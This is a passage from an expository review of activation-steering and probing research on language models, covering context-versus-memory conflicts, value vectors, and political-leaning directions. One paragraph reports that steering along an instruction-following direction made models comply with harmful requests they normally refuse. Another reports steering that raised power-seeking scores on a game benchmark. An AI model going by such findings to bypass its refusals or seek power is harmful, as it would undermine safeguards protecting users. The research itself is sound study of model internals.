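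The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so it may grow with scale. However, the researchers note that the smallest model may just be worse at processing long contexts. They tested only a few conversations. They read the activations after the answer was in place, so these scores cannot show why the model chose it.

In a separate test, they steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally pushed it towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, this pushed the model towards "no" instead, but after the conversation about consciousness it still pushed it towards "yes". A steering direction that works in an empty context can therefore have the opposite effect after a conversation, and one that works after one long conversation may not work after another.

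### When the text contradicts a stored fact

If a document states that the capital of France is London, whether a model should answer "London" or "Paris" depends on the task, since a user may want the document summarized or corrected. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) makes the choice explicit by adding "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" to the prompt. It counts an example as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. After training on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on 95% of test pairs.

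The researchers then ran the model on two prompts that differed only in this instruction, and copied attention outputs at the last position from one run to the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, yet "London" remained improbable in the model's intermediate states until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it. If so, an instruction to follow the text stops the stored answer from reaching the end of the prompt, so later layers don't have to suppress it there.

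Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in layer 16 that controls the choice. They removed the instruction from the prompt and replaced the activation's component along this direction with a fixed value, 6 to answer from the text or −6 to answer from memory. The model then gave both answers correctly on 83% of pairs. The same direction reached 73% in the version of the model without the extra training, far more than that version achieved with written instructions. Changing this one value could bring back "Paris" while the false sentence was still in the prompt, so the sentence had not damaged the stored fact. They found comparable directions in Gemma and Mistral models. The method works best when the model can copy the answer from the text, and less well when it has to reason from a false premise.

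Most real prompts don't tell the model which source to trust. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a paper on predicting what models do in such cases, collects earlier evidence on what influences them. It reports that Xie and colleagues (2024) found models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time, whereas crudely swapping one name for another makes a text implausible. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that in over 60% of cases where a passage was irrelevant, six models still disregarded an answer they had given correctly without it.

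How well the model knows a fact may also matter. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that models stuck to well-known facts, such as national capitals, more than to the names of Olympic winners, and that larger models relied more on memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found less evidence that familiarity matters. When a single source contradicted a fact and nothing prompted the model to recall its own answer, four of the five models tested followed the source at least 94% of the time, at both low and high levels of certainty. Larger models' greater reliance on memory also seems at odds with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that larger models shifted more over a conversation, though contradicting a model may affect it differently from giving it a role to play.

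Researchers agree less on which parts of the network determine whether the model answers from the context or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that favour one or the other. Li and colleagues (2025) found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so altering one head does not reliably control the answer.

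### How authoritative the text sounds

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how the prompt presented a false claim without changing the claim itself. Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt in 90% of cases when the prompt made claims such as that the grass was "definitely" purple, but in only 14% when the prompt called the claim an unverified rumour. Citing evidence, a credible source or a consensus also mattered, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

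To see whether the model uses an internal signal of authority, the researchers first found a direction from prompts in which text and memory agreed. They took the difference in means between high- and low-authority versions. Then they turned to prompts with a conflict and swapped the two versions' positions along that direction, at eight layers in turn, leaving everything else in the activations alone. They measured

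gap closure = (rise in the low-authority rate + fall in the high-authority rate) / (high-authority rate − low-authority rate)

where each rate is the share of prompts on which the model follows the text. If the swaps raised 14% to 40% and lowered 90% to 64%, the gap closure would be (26 + 26) / 76, or 68%. This was the actual result for Qwen, against 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. But because the formula adds two effects, a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, each swap therefore moved the rate by about a third of the gap in Qwen and 15% of it in OLMo. Authority along this direction contributes to the choice but doesn't determine it.

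The direction is also partly specific to the kind of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same kind of question closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from questions about colours closed only 9%. Another experiment used facts about states and countries. A direction learned from one set detected authority in the other almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but changing it at any one layer moved the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. This was a weaker intervention than the swaps at eight layers, so it may understate the direction's influence.

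Small changes in wording mattered more. In the same experiment, Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences, such as statements that each thing was itself, without changing the facts or the possible answers. The effect of authority on the model's choices fell from 45 percentage points to 12 in one set of questions and from 49 to 7 in the other.

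## Ten human values, trained in and prompted

A prompt can specify which values a model should express, as well as which facts it should rely on. Developers use system prompts such as "You value tradition" to adapt a model to a user or a culture. Training also leads models to favour some values without being prompted. If prompted and trained-in values depend on the same direction in the activations, a prompt strengthens something the model already learned in training. If they depend on different directions, a prompt could change what the model writes without changing its trained-in values.

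### Schwartz's circle

Most experiments on this question use Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory from social psychology, which proposes that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently.

| Value | What it prizes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
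| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
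| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The list forms a circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. People who care about one value, such as achievement, are likely to care about its neighbours, such as power. Values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. The theory therefore makes a testable prediction about how ten value directions in a model should be arranged.

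### A direction with a prompt and a direction without

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call a value intrinsic when a model expresses it without being told to, and prompted when the system prompt includes an instruction to express it. They worked mainly with small instruction-tuned models, especially Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Han and colleagues started from 26,334 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. The model answered these messages under an empty system prompt and, separately, under a system prompt that set a value, such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition. They drew these value prompts at random from 500 variants so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

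GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then rated how far each reply supported or opposed the value. The researchers used these ratings to separate replies that expressed the value from those that did not. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each reply, then took the difference between the two groups' means. They did this separately for each condition, which gave every value an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector at each layer.

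The two vectors for a value overlap. To see what each contributes alone, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other, with the same projection that removes a direction from an activation:

intrinsic remainder = v_int − ((v_int·v_prompt) / (v_prompt·v_prompt)) × v_prompt

Swapping the two vectors in the same formula gives the prompted remainder. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (5, 0) and the prompted vector is (4, 3). Their dot product is 20 and each has squared length 25, so the fraction is 0.8. The intrinsic remainder is (5, 0) − 0.8 × (4, 3) = (1.8, −2.4), and the prompted remainder is (4, 3) − 0.8 × (5, 0) = (0, 3). Each remainder is at right angles to the other's original vector and has length 3 instead of 5.

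They used singular value decomposition to extract the common part, which is the axis that best fits both vectors. When the vectors are equally long, this axis lies along their sum, here (9, 3). The contrast between them lies along their difference, (1, −3).

### What steering with each part did

Han and colleagues added these vectors to the activations while the model filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. Respondents rate, on a six-point scale, how similar they are to each person it describes. The researchers also had the model answer in its own words, and GPT-4o scored those answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rise in score over the ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

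| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic remainder | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The researchers derived all the vectors from English text, so the gains in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean suggest that the vectors represent more than English vocabulary. Without the overlap between the intrinsic and prompted vectors, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept almost three quarters. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vectors contain something beyond this overlap.

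The gap between the remainders may be smaller than it appears on the questionnaire. In free text, the two had nearly the same effect in this model. Questionnaire scores are also capped at 6, and prompted vectors brought the English score to 5.76 at a slightly higher strength, so a vector could weaken somewhat near the cap without losing many points. The steering formula also multiplies both vectors by the same number without equalizing their lengths, so a prompted vector would have a stronger effect if it were longer. The conclusion has better support in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the prompted remainder raised free-text scores by about 0.35 at the lower of two strengths and the intrinsic remainder raised them by only 0.03.

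Some evidence also suggests that the vectors affect more than self-description. In the text-based games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, steering Qwen towards power raised its power-seeking score by 6.6% with the intrinsic vector and 11.3% with the prompted one. Steering towards benevolence lowered that score by about 3% with either vector.

Intrinsic steering produced more varied replies than prompted steering, and when Han and colleagues converted the vectors into scores for vocabulary words, the intrinsic ones spread their weight over many more words. For achievement, replies under intrinsic steering often contained "work" and "project", whereas those under prompted steering often contained "achievement" and "goals". To test whether the system prompts had simply supplied these words, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described the behaviour without naming the value. The vocabulary spread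 of the prompted vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.141 to 0.159, compared with 0.313 for the intrinsic vectors.

### How much depends on the labels

All these vectors depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of which replies express a value. Three people checked 300 of its judgements and agreed with 91.5% of them on average. Agreement ranged from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism, so the labels seem accurate enough for a difference in means, which still works with some errors.

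Even when the labels are accurate, the resulting vector can measure more than the intended value. In the one pair of examples that Han and colleagues print, the reply that expresses achievement answers "How can I increase my salary?", while the other reply answers a question about not measuring one's worth by productivity. If the questions in one group are about careers and those in the other are about rest, the difference between the groups includes the topic. Using many questions averages out chance differences between the groups, but not a systematic one like this.

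Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, ran into this problem with the value of security. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without this value, "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the texts with it, and the two groups shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to reverse the value while changing as little else as possible, which raised the number of shared words to 17. Han and colleagues did not match their replies this way, but their questionnaire and game results make it unlikely that their vectors contain only topics.

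"Intrinsic" means only that no system prompt asked for the value. A user who wants a higher salary has already invited an answer about achievement, so these replies reflect the user's request as well as the model's training.

### A general instruction-following component

Han and colleagues next subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, far above what unrelated directions would give. They should have had little in common if each prompt only strengthened the value it named. The mean direction of the differences accounted for 48 to 68% of the variation among them. Han and colleagues interpret this direction as a general component that makes the model comply with instructions, whatever the value.

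The experiment's design gives a reason to expect something like this. When the system prompt asks for a value, only the replies that express it follow the prompt. Each of the ten prompted vectors therefore measures compliance as well as the value.

To test their interpretation, the researchers added the mean direction while models worked on other tasks. In tests where the system prompt also gave models a character to play, adding the direction made them comply far more often with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Ordinary instructions are a better test of a general component because they don't conflict with safety training. The researchers tested translating a sentence with a requested grammatical gender and meeting simple requirements that a program can check, such as including a keyword or using a certain format.

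| Task | Model | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Requested gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 45% | 52% |
| Checkable requirements | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Checkable requirements | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Checkable requirements | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

Two of the three models met only about half as many requirements after an instruction-following component was added, which should not have made them worse at following instructions. Han and colleagues reply that the direction can bring out only abilities a model already has. This would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop, since Llama could already meet 30% of the requirements before steering. The drop may come from the general disturbance that strong steering causes. The results for these two tasks don't include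 a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would have shown how much disturbance to expect.

The common direction could represent something narrower, taking on a described character, and this interpretation fits most of the evidence at least as well. All five system prompt templates told the model what it, or a character it was to play, cared about. This interpretation would also explain the result with harmful requests. Only the small gains in translation suggest that the direction represents something broader.

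It is also unclear whether a prompt adds a component or removes one. If every intrinsic vector included a component for presenting several sides of a question, and no prompted vector did, that alone would give the ten differences a common direction. Han and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that the common direction may work by weakening refusals or the model's tendency to consider alternative views.

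### Whether the circle appears inside models

Each vector could steer its own value without reflecting how the ten values are related, so Han and colleagues compared the shared axes with Schwartz's circle. They reduced the ten axes to points on a plane, which kept 72.5% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B, and the points formed clusters matching the theory's four groups. The axes of contrast between prompted and intrinsic vectors showed no such pattern, which supports the view that the overlap between the vectors represents the meaning of the values.

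To measure the fit, the researchers rotated and scaled the points to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Four groups, shared axes | Four groups, random directions | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |
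| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |

Even random directions score above 0.5 because there are only four points to fit. The shared axes do better in every model, so the broad arrangement is probably real, but the margins are modest and the uncertainty ranges overlap. When all ten values are fitted, the shared axes clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. Shuffling the value labels gave even lower scores, about 0.17 in each model, and Han and colleagues rely mainly on that comparison to argue that the fine order is not random.

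Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle in more detail, with a later version of the theory that has 20 narrower values. Neighbours on this circle are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity of two values is

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers built about 26,000 examples, each with a question, one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. They used several steering methods to derive a vector for each value, and subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each. They checked whether the pairs of values that are most compatible under the theory had the most similar vectors. The table gives the rank correlation for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 means exactly the predicted order and 0 means no relation.

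| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimised to produce the desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Optimised on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Vectors that come from comparing activations partly reproduce the circle, while vectors that researchers optimise directly for the desired output steer the target value about as well without reproducing it. Many different vectors can evidently push a model towards the same answers, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents the value as people understand it.

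The correlation was lower after instruction tuning for every method. All three models in Han and colleagues' test of the circle were instruction-tuned, which may partly explain why the order of the ten values was so faint. Larger models in the same family reproduced the circle better, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it did so. Using the difference in means, Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the comparison, had a correlation of 0.38, below the 0.41 of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

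Part of this pattern could come from the data rather than the model. Some examples are labelled with several values, and if compatible values often share examples, that alone would make their vectors similar. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a subset that favoured examples with a single label. The correlations fell but remained significant, and the difference between the methods persisted. The published p-values, which are as low as 10⁻¹³, are harder to accept. They match the standard formula for 190 independent pairs, but these pairs are not independent, because each of the 20 values appears in 19 of them.

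Jin and colleagues found a similar mixture in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same group tended to have similar vectors, but so did some that the theory places in opposing groups, such as security and self-direction. They conclude that the model has some understanding of how human values are related but does not reproduce the human system. Even a perfect match with the theory's circle would not show that a model holds these values. A model could learn from human writing that people who praise achievement often praise power too, without valuing either.

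### Steering one value and measuring the others

If the circle describes how the model uses values, steering towards achievement should also raise power and lower universalism. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this for every ordered pair of their 20 values. They steered the model towards one value, had it choose between two answers to questions about another, and recorded the change in how often it chose the answer that expressed the second value.

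Some vectors affect everything, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each measured value. They then computed

transfer score = average of (adjusted change × predicted similarity)

Vectors from the difference in means and the sparse autoencoder scored clearly above zero in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The optimised vectors scored near zero, so they changed related values in ways the theory does not predict. This is the best evidence that the arrangement of the vectors matters for behaviour.

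The score doesn't establish Abootorabi and colleagues' claim that steering towards a value suppresses its opposites. If a vector raises a neighbouring value by 10 points and an opposite one by 2, and its average effect is 6, the adjusted changes are +4 and −4. They contribute 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 and −4 × −1 = 4 to the total, which looks like ideal agreement with the theory even though the opposite value went up. The score shows that compatible values gain more than opposing ones, but testing for suppression would require the unadjusted changes.

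A method's score for reproducing the circle also predicted its transfer only slightly better than plain steering success did, with a correlation 0.06 higher. For a version of the score based on the theory's groups, the correlation was 0.18 higher than for steering success.

### Whether prompts or steering work better

A developer who wants a model to express a value can write a prompt or change the model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares how well the two approaches bring a given concept into a model's answers. On two Gemma 2 models, prompting beat all the steering methods tested, including sparse autoencoder features. Instruction-tuned models are trained to do what a prompt asks, so prompting has an advantage whenever the user can put the goal into words.

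Steering also has reliability problems that average scores can hide. Braun found that some behaviours were much harder to steer than others, and in Lampinen and colleagues' tests the same direction had opposite effects after different conversations. The value vectors' effects also varied with the model, language and steering strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the prompted vectors raised questionnaire scores in all five languages at a strength of 2. At a strength of 4, they raised the English score by 1.02 but lowered the Chinese score by 1.71 and the Korean score by 1.10. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they lowered the Korean score by about 1.6 even at a strength of 2.

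One remedy is to adjust the strength to each activation. Jin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise a value and used its weights, w, as the steering direction. They then applied the smallest change that would make the probe confident that the value was present:

strength = (required score − current score) / length of w

If the required probe score is 3, the activation scores 1, and w has a length of 0.5, the strength is (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4. An activation that already scores above 3 stays unchanged. A separate classifier switches steering off for questions unrelated to the value. The model's score on four subjects from a knowledge test fell from 0.476 to 0.272 without this classifier, and to 0.455 with it.

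Three people rated answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. They judged that the model prioritized the intended value in 79 to 87% of answers with this method, compared with 30 to 43% when a prompt asked it to play someone with that value. The method also worked when the prompt asked the model to play someone who violated the value. The method's advantage over prompting contradicts the general result of *AxBench*, but the comparison used an older model and one style of prompt, and a more explicit instruction might have done better.

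*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results. Its system steers a model towards several values in turn, and a second model combines the answers. The paper compares this with a method that prompts for different personas. On health questions, *VISPA* covered more of the relevant values with five of the seven combining models, but fewer with the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. On general questions that asked for a particular value, the two methods were almost level, at 37.3% and 37.7% accuracy. *VISPA* also chooses which values are relevant to each question, so its gains may come from that choice rather than from steering. In later experiments on hiring decisions, an internal edit worked better than prompts.

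Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, made a closer comparison by giving prompts and steering the same target values. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 people in the United States, and wrote 1,501 situations in which values conflict. For each person and situation, they computed

priority of a value = its importance to the person × its relevance to the situation

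and selected the two values with the highest priority. If security scores 1.5 for a person but is only half relevant, its priority is 0.75, and a fully relevant value with an importance of 0.9 comes before it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote advice under several conditions. GPT-4o-mini rated the values in each reply, and the researchers correlated the ranking with the person's own. GPT-4o rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

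| Condition | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with the person's whole profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with the selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering towards the selected values | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt with the selected values, and steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Further training on the selected values | 0.377 | 3.70 |
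| Prompt with the selected values, and further training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The targeted prompt did slightly better than steering and harmed reasoning less. Its lead may come partly from extra information, because it also included relevant values that mattered little to the person, which the steering vectors did not cover. The prompt with the whole profile did worse than either, so selecting the relevant values mattered more than whether they were applied through a prompt or steering.

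Prompting and steering together did better than either alone. Han and colleagues' results suggest this might be because a prompt and an added vector act partly through different directions. But a second push along the same direction could have a similar effect, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not examine the activations to find out which was the case.

The gains in this table are based on a model's ratings, which correlated only 0.48 with human ratings. When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, the targeted prompt raised the scores for the selected values slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, and left the others unchanged. When the prompt was combined with further training, people rated the reasoning at 3.88 and GPT-4o rated it at 3.41, so reasoning may have declined less than GPT-4o's ratings suggest. People did not rate any steered replies.

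People who put power or achievement first got replies that matched their values less well, whether the researchers used prompts, steering or further training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the cautious, helpful manner that models learn in training. Han and colleagues found that steering raised scores most for values the model had expressed weakly at first. This fits with the weaker match for power and achievement, because a value that starts low can gain the most and still end up below the others.

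## Political leaning and neutrality inside models

Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge which replies expressed a value, because no public record shows how strongly a text expresses a value such as achievement. Political leaning in the United States is easier to label. Members of Congress belong to a party and vote on bills, so researchers can train probes on public records instead of a model's labels. They have found directions inside models that separate left from right, but it is harder to say which point along such a direction is neutral.

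### Probes trained on voting records

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, labelled lawmakers with their DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on voting records and run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They gave three chat models a prompt for each of 552 politicians in office between 2019 and 2021. The prompt asked for a statement and ended "In 2019, [name] said that".

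They read the output of each attention head separately instead of the whole residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needed 1,024 probes. Because the probes predict a number, not a class, the researchers used ridge regression, which minimises

sum of (voting score − w·x)² + λ × (squared length of w)

where x is the head's output. The second term discourages large weights that fit accidents of the training data.

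The best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the voting scores of politicians left out of training. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes had not just memorised arbitrary labels.

Party membership alone could account for most of this accuracy. If lawmakers split evenly into two parties whose voting scores don't overlap, a probe that separates the parties but ranks members at random within each party would have a rank correlation of 0.75. A probe that gives everyone in a party the same score would reach 0.87, but real probes almost never produce ties, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison. The probes probably do capture some differences within parties.

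To test whether the models had simply memorised published voting scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to 400 news outlets, which have no voting record, using prompts that ended "[outlet] reported that". The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts score outlets on a left-to-right political scale. Memorised voting scores can't explain this correlation, but the models may have stored each outlet's reputation.

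The probes also responded to text that didn't name anyone. While Mistral-7b-instruct wrote an essay on abortion, their score moved towards liberal during the arguments for choice and towards conservative during the arguments against it. The score seems to follow the view expressed in the current text, whether or not the model favours it.

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added a multiple of each probe's weights to its head's output, scaled by how much that output normally varies. They steered 16 to 96 heads at a time this way while the models wrote about nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 texts on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample. When they steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering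 therefore shifted the slant, but much of the variation had other causes. Steering in the later layers had almost no effect.

### Labelling, voting and rewriting

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested the same kind of steering on other tasks, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first task, the models labelled 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when steered to the left and liberal when steered to the right. Zhang compares this to a change of viewpoint, since the political centre looks conservative to someone on the far left.

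Llama 3.1 moved the opposite way in four of five settings, calling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang infers that this model represents its own leaning and the leaning it perceives in a text along the same axis. A simpler explanation is that steering to the left makes the model more likely to answer with the word "liberal". The correlations between steering strength and label were mostly above 0.8 in absolute value, but each was calculated from average labels at seven strengths, so they measure how consistently the labels shifted, not how far.

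In the second task, the prompt asked how a liberal or a conservative would vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often, while Llama 3.1 shifted as expected and Qwen hardly changed. So a direction that affects how a model writes about politics doesn't necessarily control the votes it simulates.

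Zhang's 2026 thesis extends this work to models that also process images. Zhang suggests that the persona in the prompt may fix the model's internal state so firmly that steering has little further effect. Zhang also raises the possibility that vote choice depends on other representations, such as what the model has learned about each candidate. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a single political axis can confound several concepts.

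In the third task, Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite the statements without liberal or conservative bias, and GPT-5 rated the results. Without steering, the example printed in the paper is balanced. When Zhang steered the model to the left, its rewrites leaned further left overall, and it added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights. Steering to the right made the rewrites more conservative and the printed example incoherent. The prompt was the same each time, so the instruction to be neutral did not cancel the effect of steering the model's activations.

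### One direction before and after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to examine what training did to the partisan direction in a model that gives neutral answers. Tam trained a logistic regression probe on the tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party, and used the probe's direction for the comparison. At layer 18, the probe had an AUROC of 0.935, with average scores of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets.

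Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. She scored each version's layer 18 activations along this direction.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

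The base and tuned models also produced different texts. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", whereas the tuned model's output described the topic as complex and set out arguments for and against. When prompted about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model wrote in the organisation's voice, while the tuned model described it and listed its positions. Both models gave similar advice on cooking a steak.

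The Heritage prompt has the highest score and accounts for much of the base model's range. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, almost three times that of the tuned model. So the tuned model's narrower spread doesn't depend on one prompt, but it may not be specifically political. Tam compares the spread only along the partisan direction, and tuning could have reduced it along many unrelated directions too. Prompt format could also contribute, since tuned models usually receive text wrapped in formatting tokens. If the activations come from the last of those tokens, they would resemble one another whatever the prompt was about.

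The base model's scores are also hard to interpret, because the probe was trained only on the tuned model. Tam acknowledges that these scores shouldn't be read as partisan positions, although the base model's texts often matched them. A probe trained on the base model would show whether that model has the same direction. The evidence that the tuned model can represent partisanship is strong, but without such a probe, the claim that it inherited this structure unchanged from the base model is an inference.

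### Why zero need not be neutral

Tam found the tuned model's replies balanced on every political prompt, even though its scores would place it well to the right if zero on this axis meant neutral. Its average score of 0.169 is about twice that of Republican tweets, and almost all its prompts score above zero.

The score includes anything in the activation that happens to lie along the direction:

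score = part from political leaning + part from everything else

For congressional tweets, a score of zero is close to the midpoint between the two parties' averages. In another kind of text, features other than political leaning, such as style, may add a different amount to the average score, which moves the neutral point. If the style of an assistant's reply adds 0.17, a balanced reply scores 0.17, and a reply that scores zero leans towards the Democrats. To find the neutral point for replies, researchers would need replies whose leaning they already know.

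Tam used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations for the tweets to break down the 0.169. A learned constant, the same for every prompt, contributed 0.114, active features 0.041, and reconstruction error 0.013. She says the constant reflects the position of the average congressional tweet. That can't be right on the scale she reports, because the average across both parties must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080. Either the constant differs from the average tweet, or the tweets and prompts were scored from different zero points. In the second case, much of the apparent lean would come from where zero was placed.

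On each prompt, about 34 features pushed the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it back by 0.191, leaving a net Republican push of 0.041. The feature that contributed most to this net push was active on tweets with numbered points, citations and formal investigative language. The tweets that activated it most were mainly Republican but covered many topics. Tam concludes that it represents a formal style that alignment training encourages. This is plausible, though the feature supplied only about a seventh of the 0.232.

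### Did training cut the link to the output?

Tam argues that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model generates. Her evidence includes five features, which she named by reading the 30 tweets on which each was most active. One responded to attacks on Biden, and another to progressive advocacy. These features were occasionally active on the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five were exactly zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

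An exact zero here does not rule out a weak political signal, because this autoencoder keeps only the 64 most active features for each text and sets the rest to zero. The feature names are also uncertain. In the base model, the feature named for social justice advocacy was active on prompts about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

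To test causation, Tam steered both models along two of the policy features and three style features. Adding the same vector had to change the partisan score equally in both models, by simple arithmetic, but it affected their text differently. Without steering, the base model had called federal diversity programmes a good idea, but when steered along the anti-Biden feature, it called them "a joke". The tuned model still described what the programmes were designed to do.

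This is the only one of the paper's three printed political examples in which the base model's output changes sides. In the other two, she steered the model towards progressive advocacy on prompts it had already completed progressively. She also presents the results as examples, without independent ratings of the texts.

Her companion study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), provides evidence against a severed link. She steered the same tuned model at the same layer, but along the full partisan direction. When steered left, the model wrote that "Medicare for All", a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be more equitable and effective, and when steered right, it called the proposal a nightmare for taxpayers. Zhang also changed the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers by steering its attention heads.

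The partisan direction can therefore still affect this model's output. Both of Tam's studies are consistent with the narrower claim that two individual policy features, at the strengths she tested, were too weak to overcome the tuned model's tendency to give balanced answers. *The Neutral Mask* also includes steering along the full direction as a control but prints none of the resulting texts. Comparing the base and tuned models' texts would be the most direct test of whether training weakened the link.

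Both studies also examine only one model, which has 8 billion weights. Tam acknowledges that other models and training methods may give different results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for political neutrality, because the tuned version has also learned to answer as an assistant instead of continuing a text.

### What the model infers about a user's party

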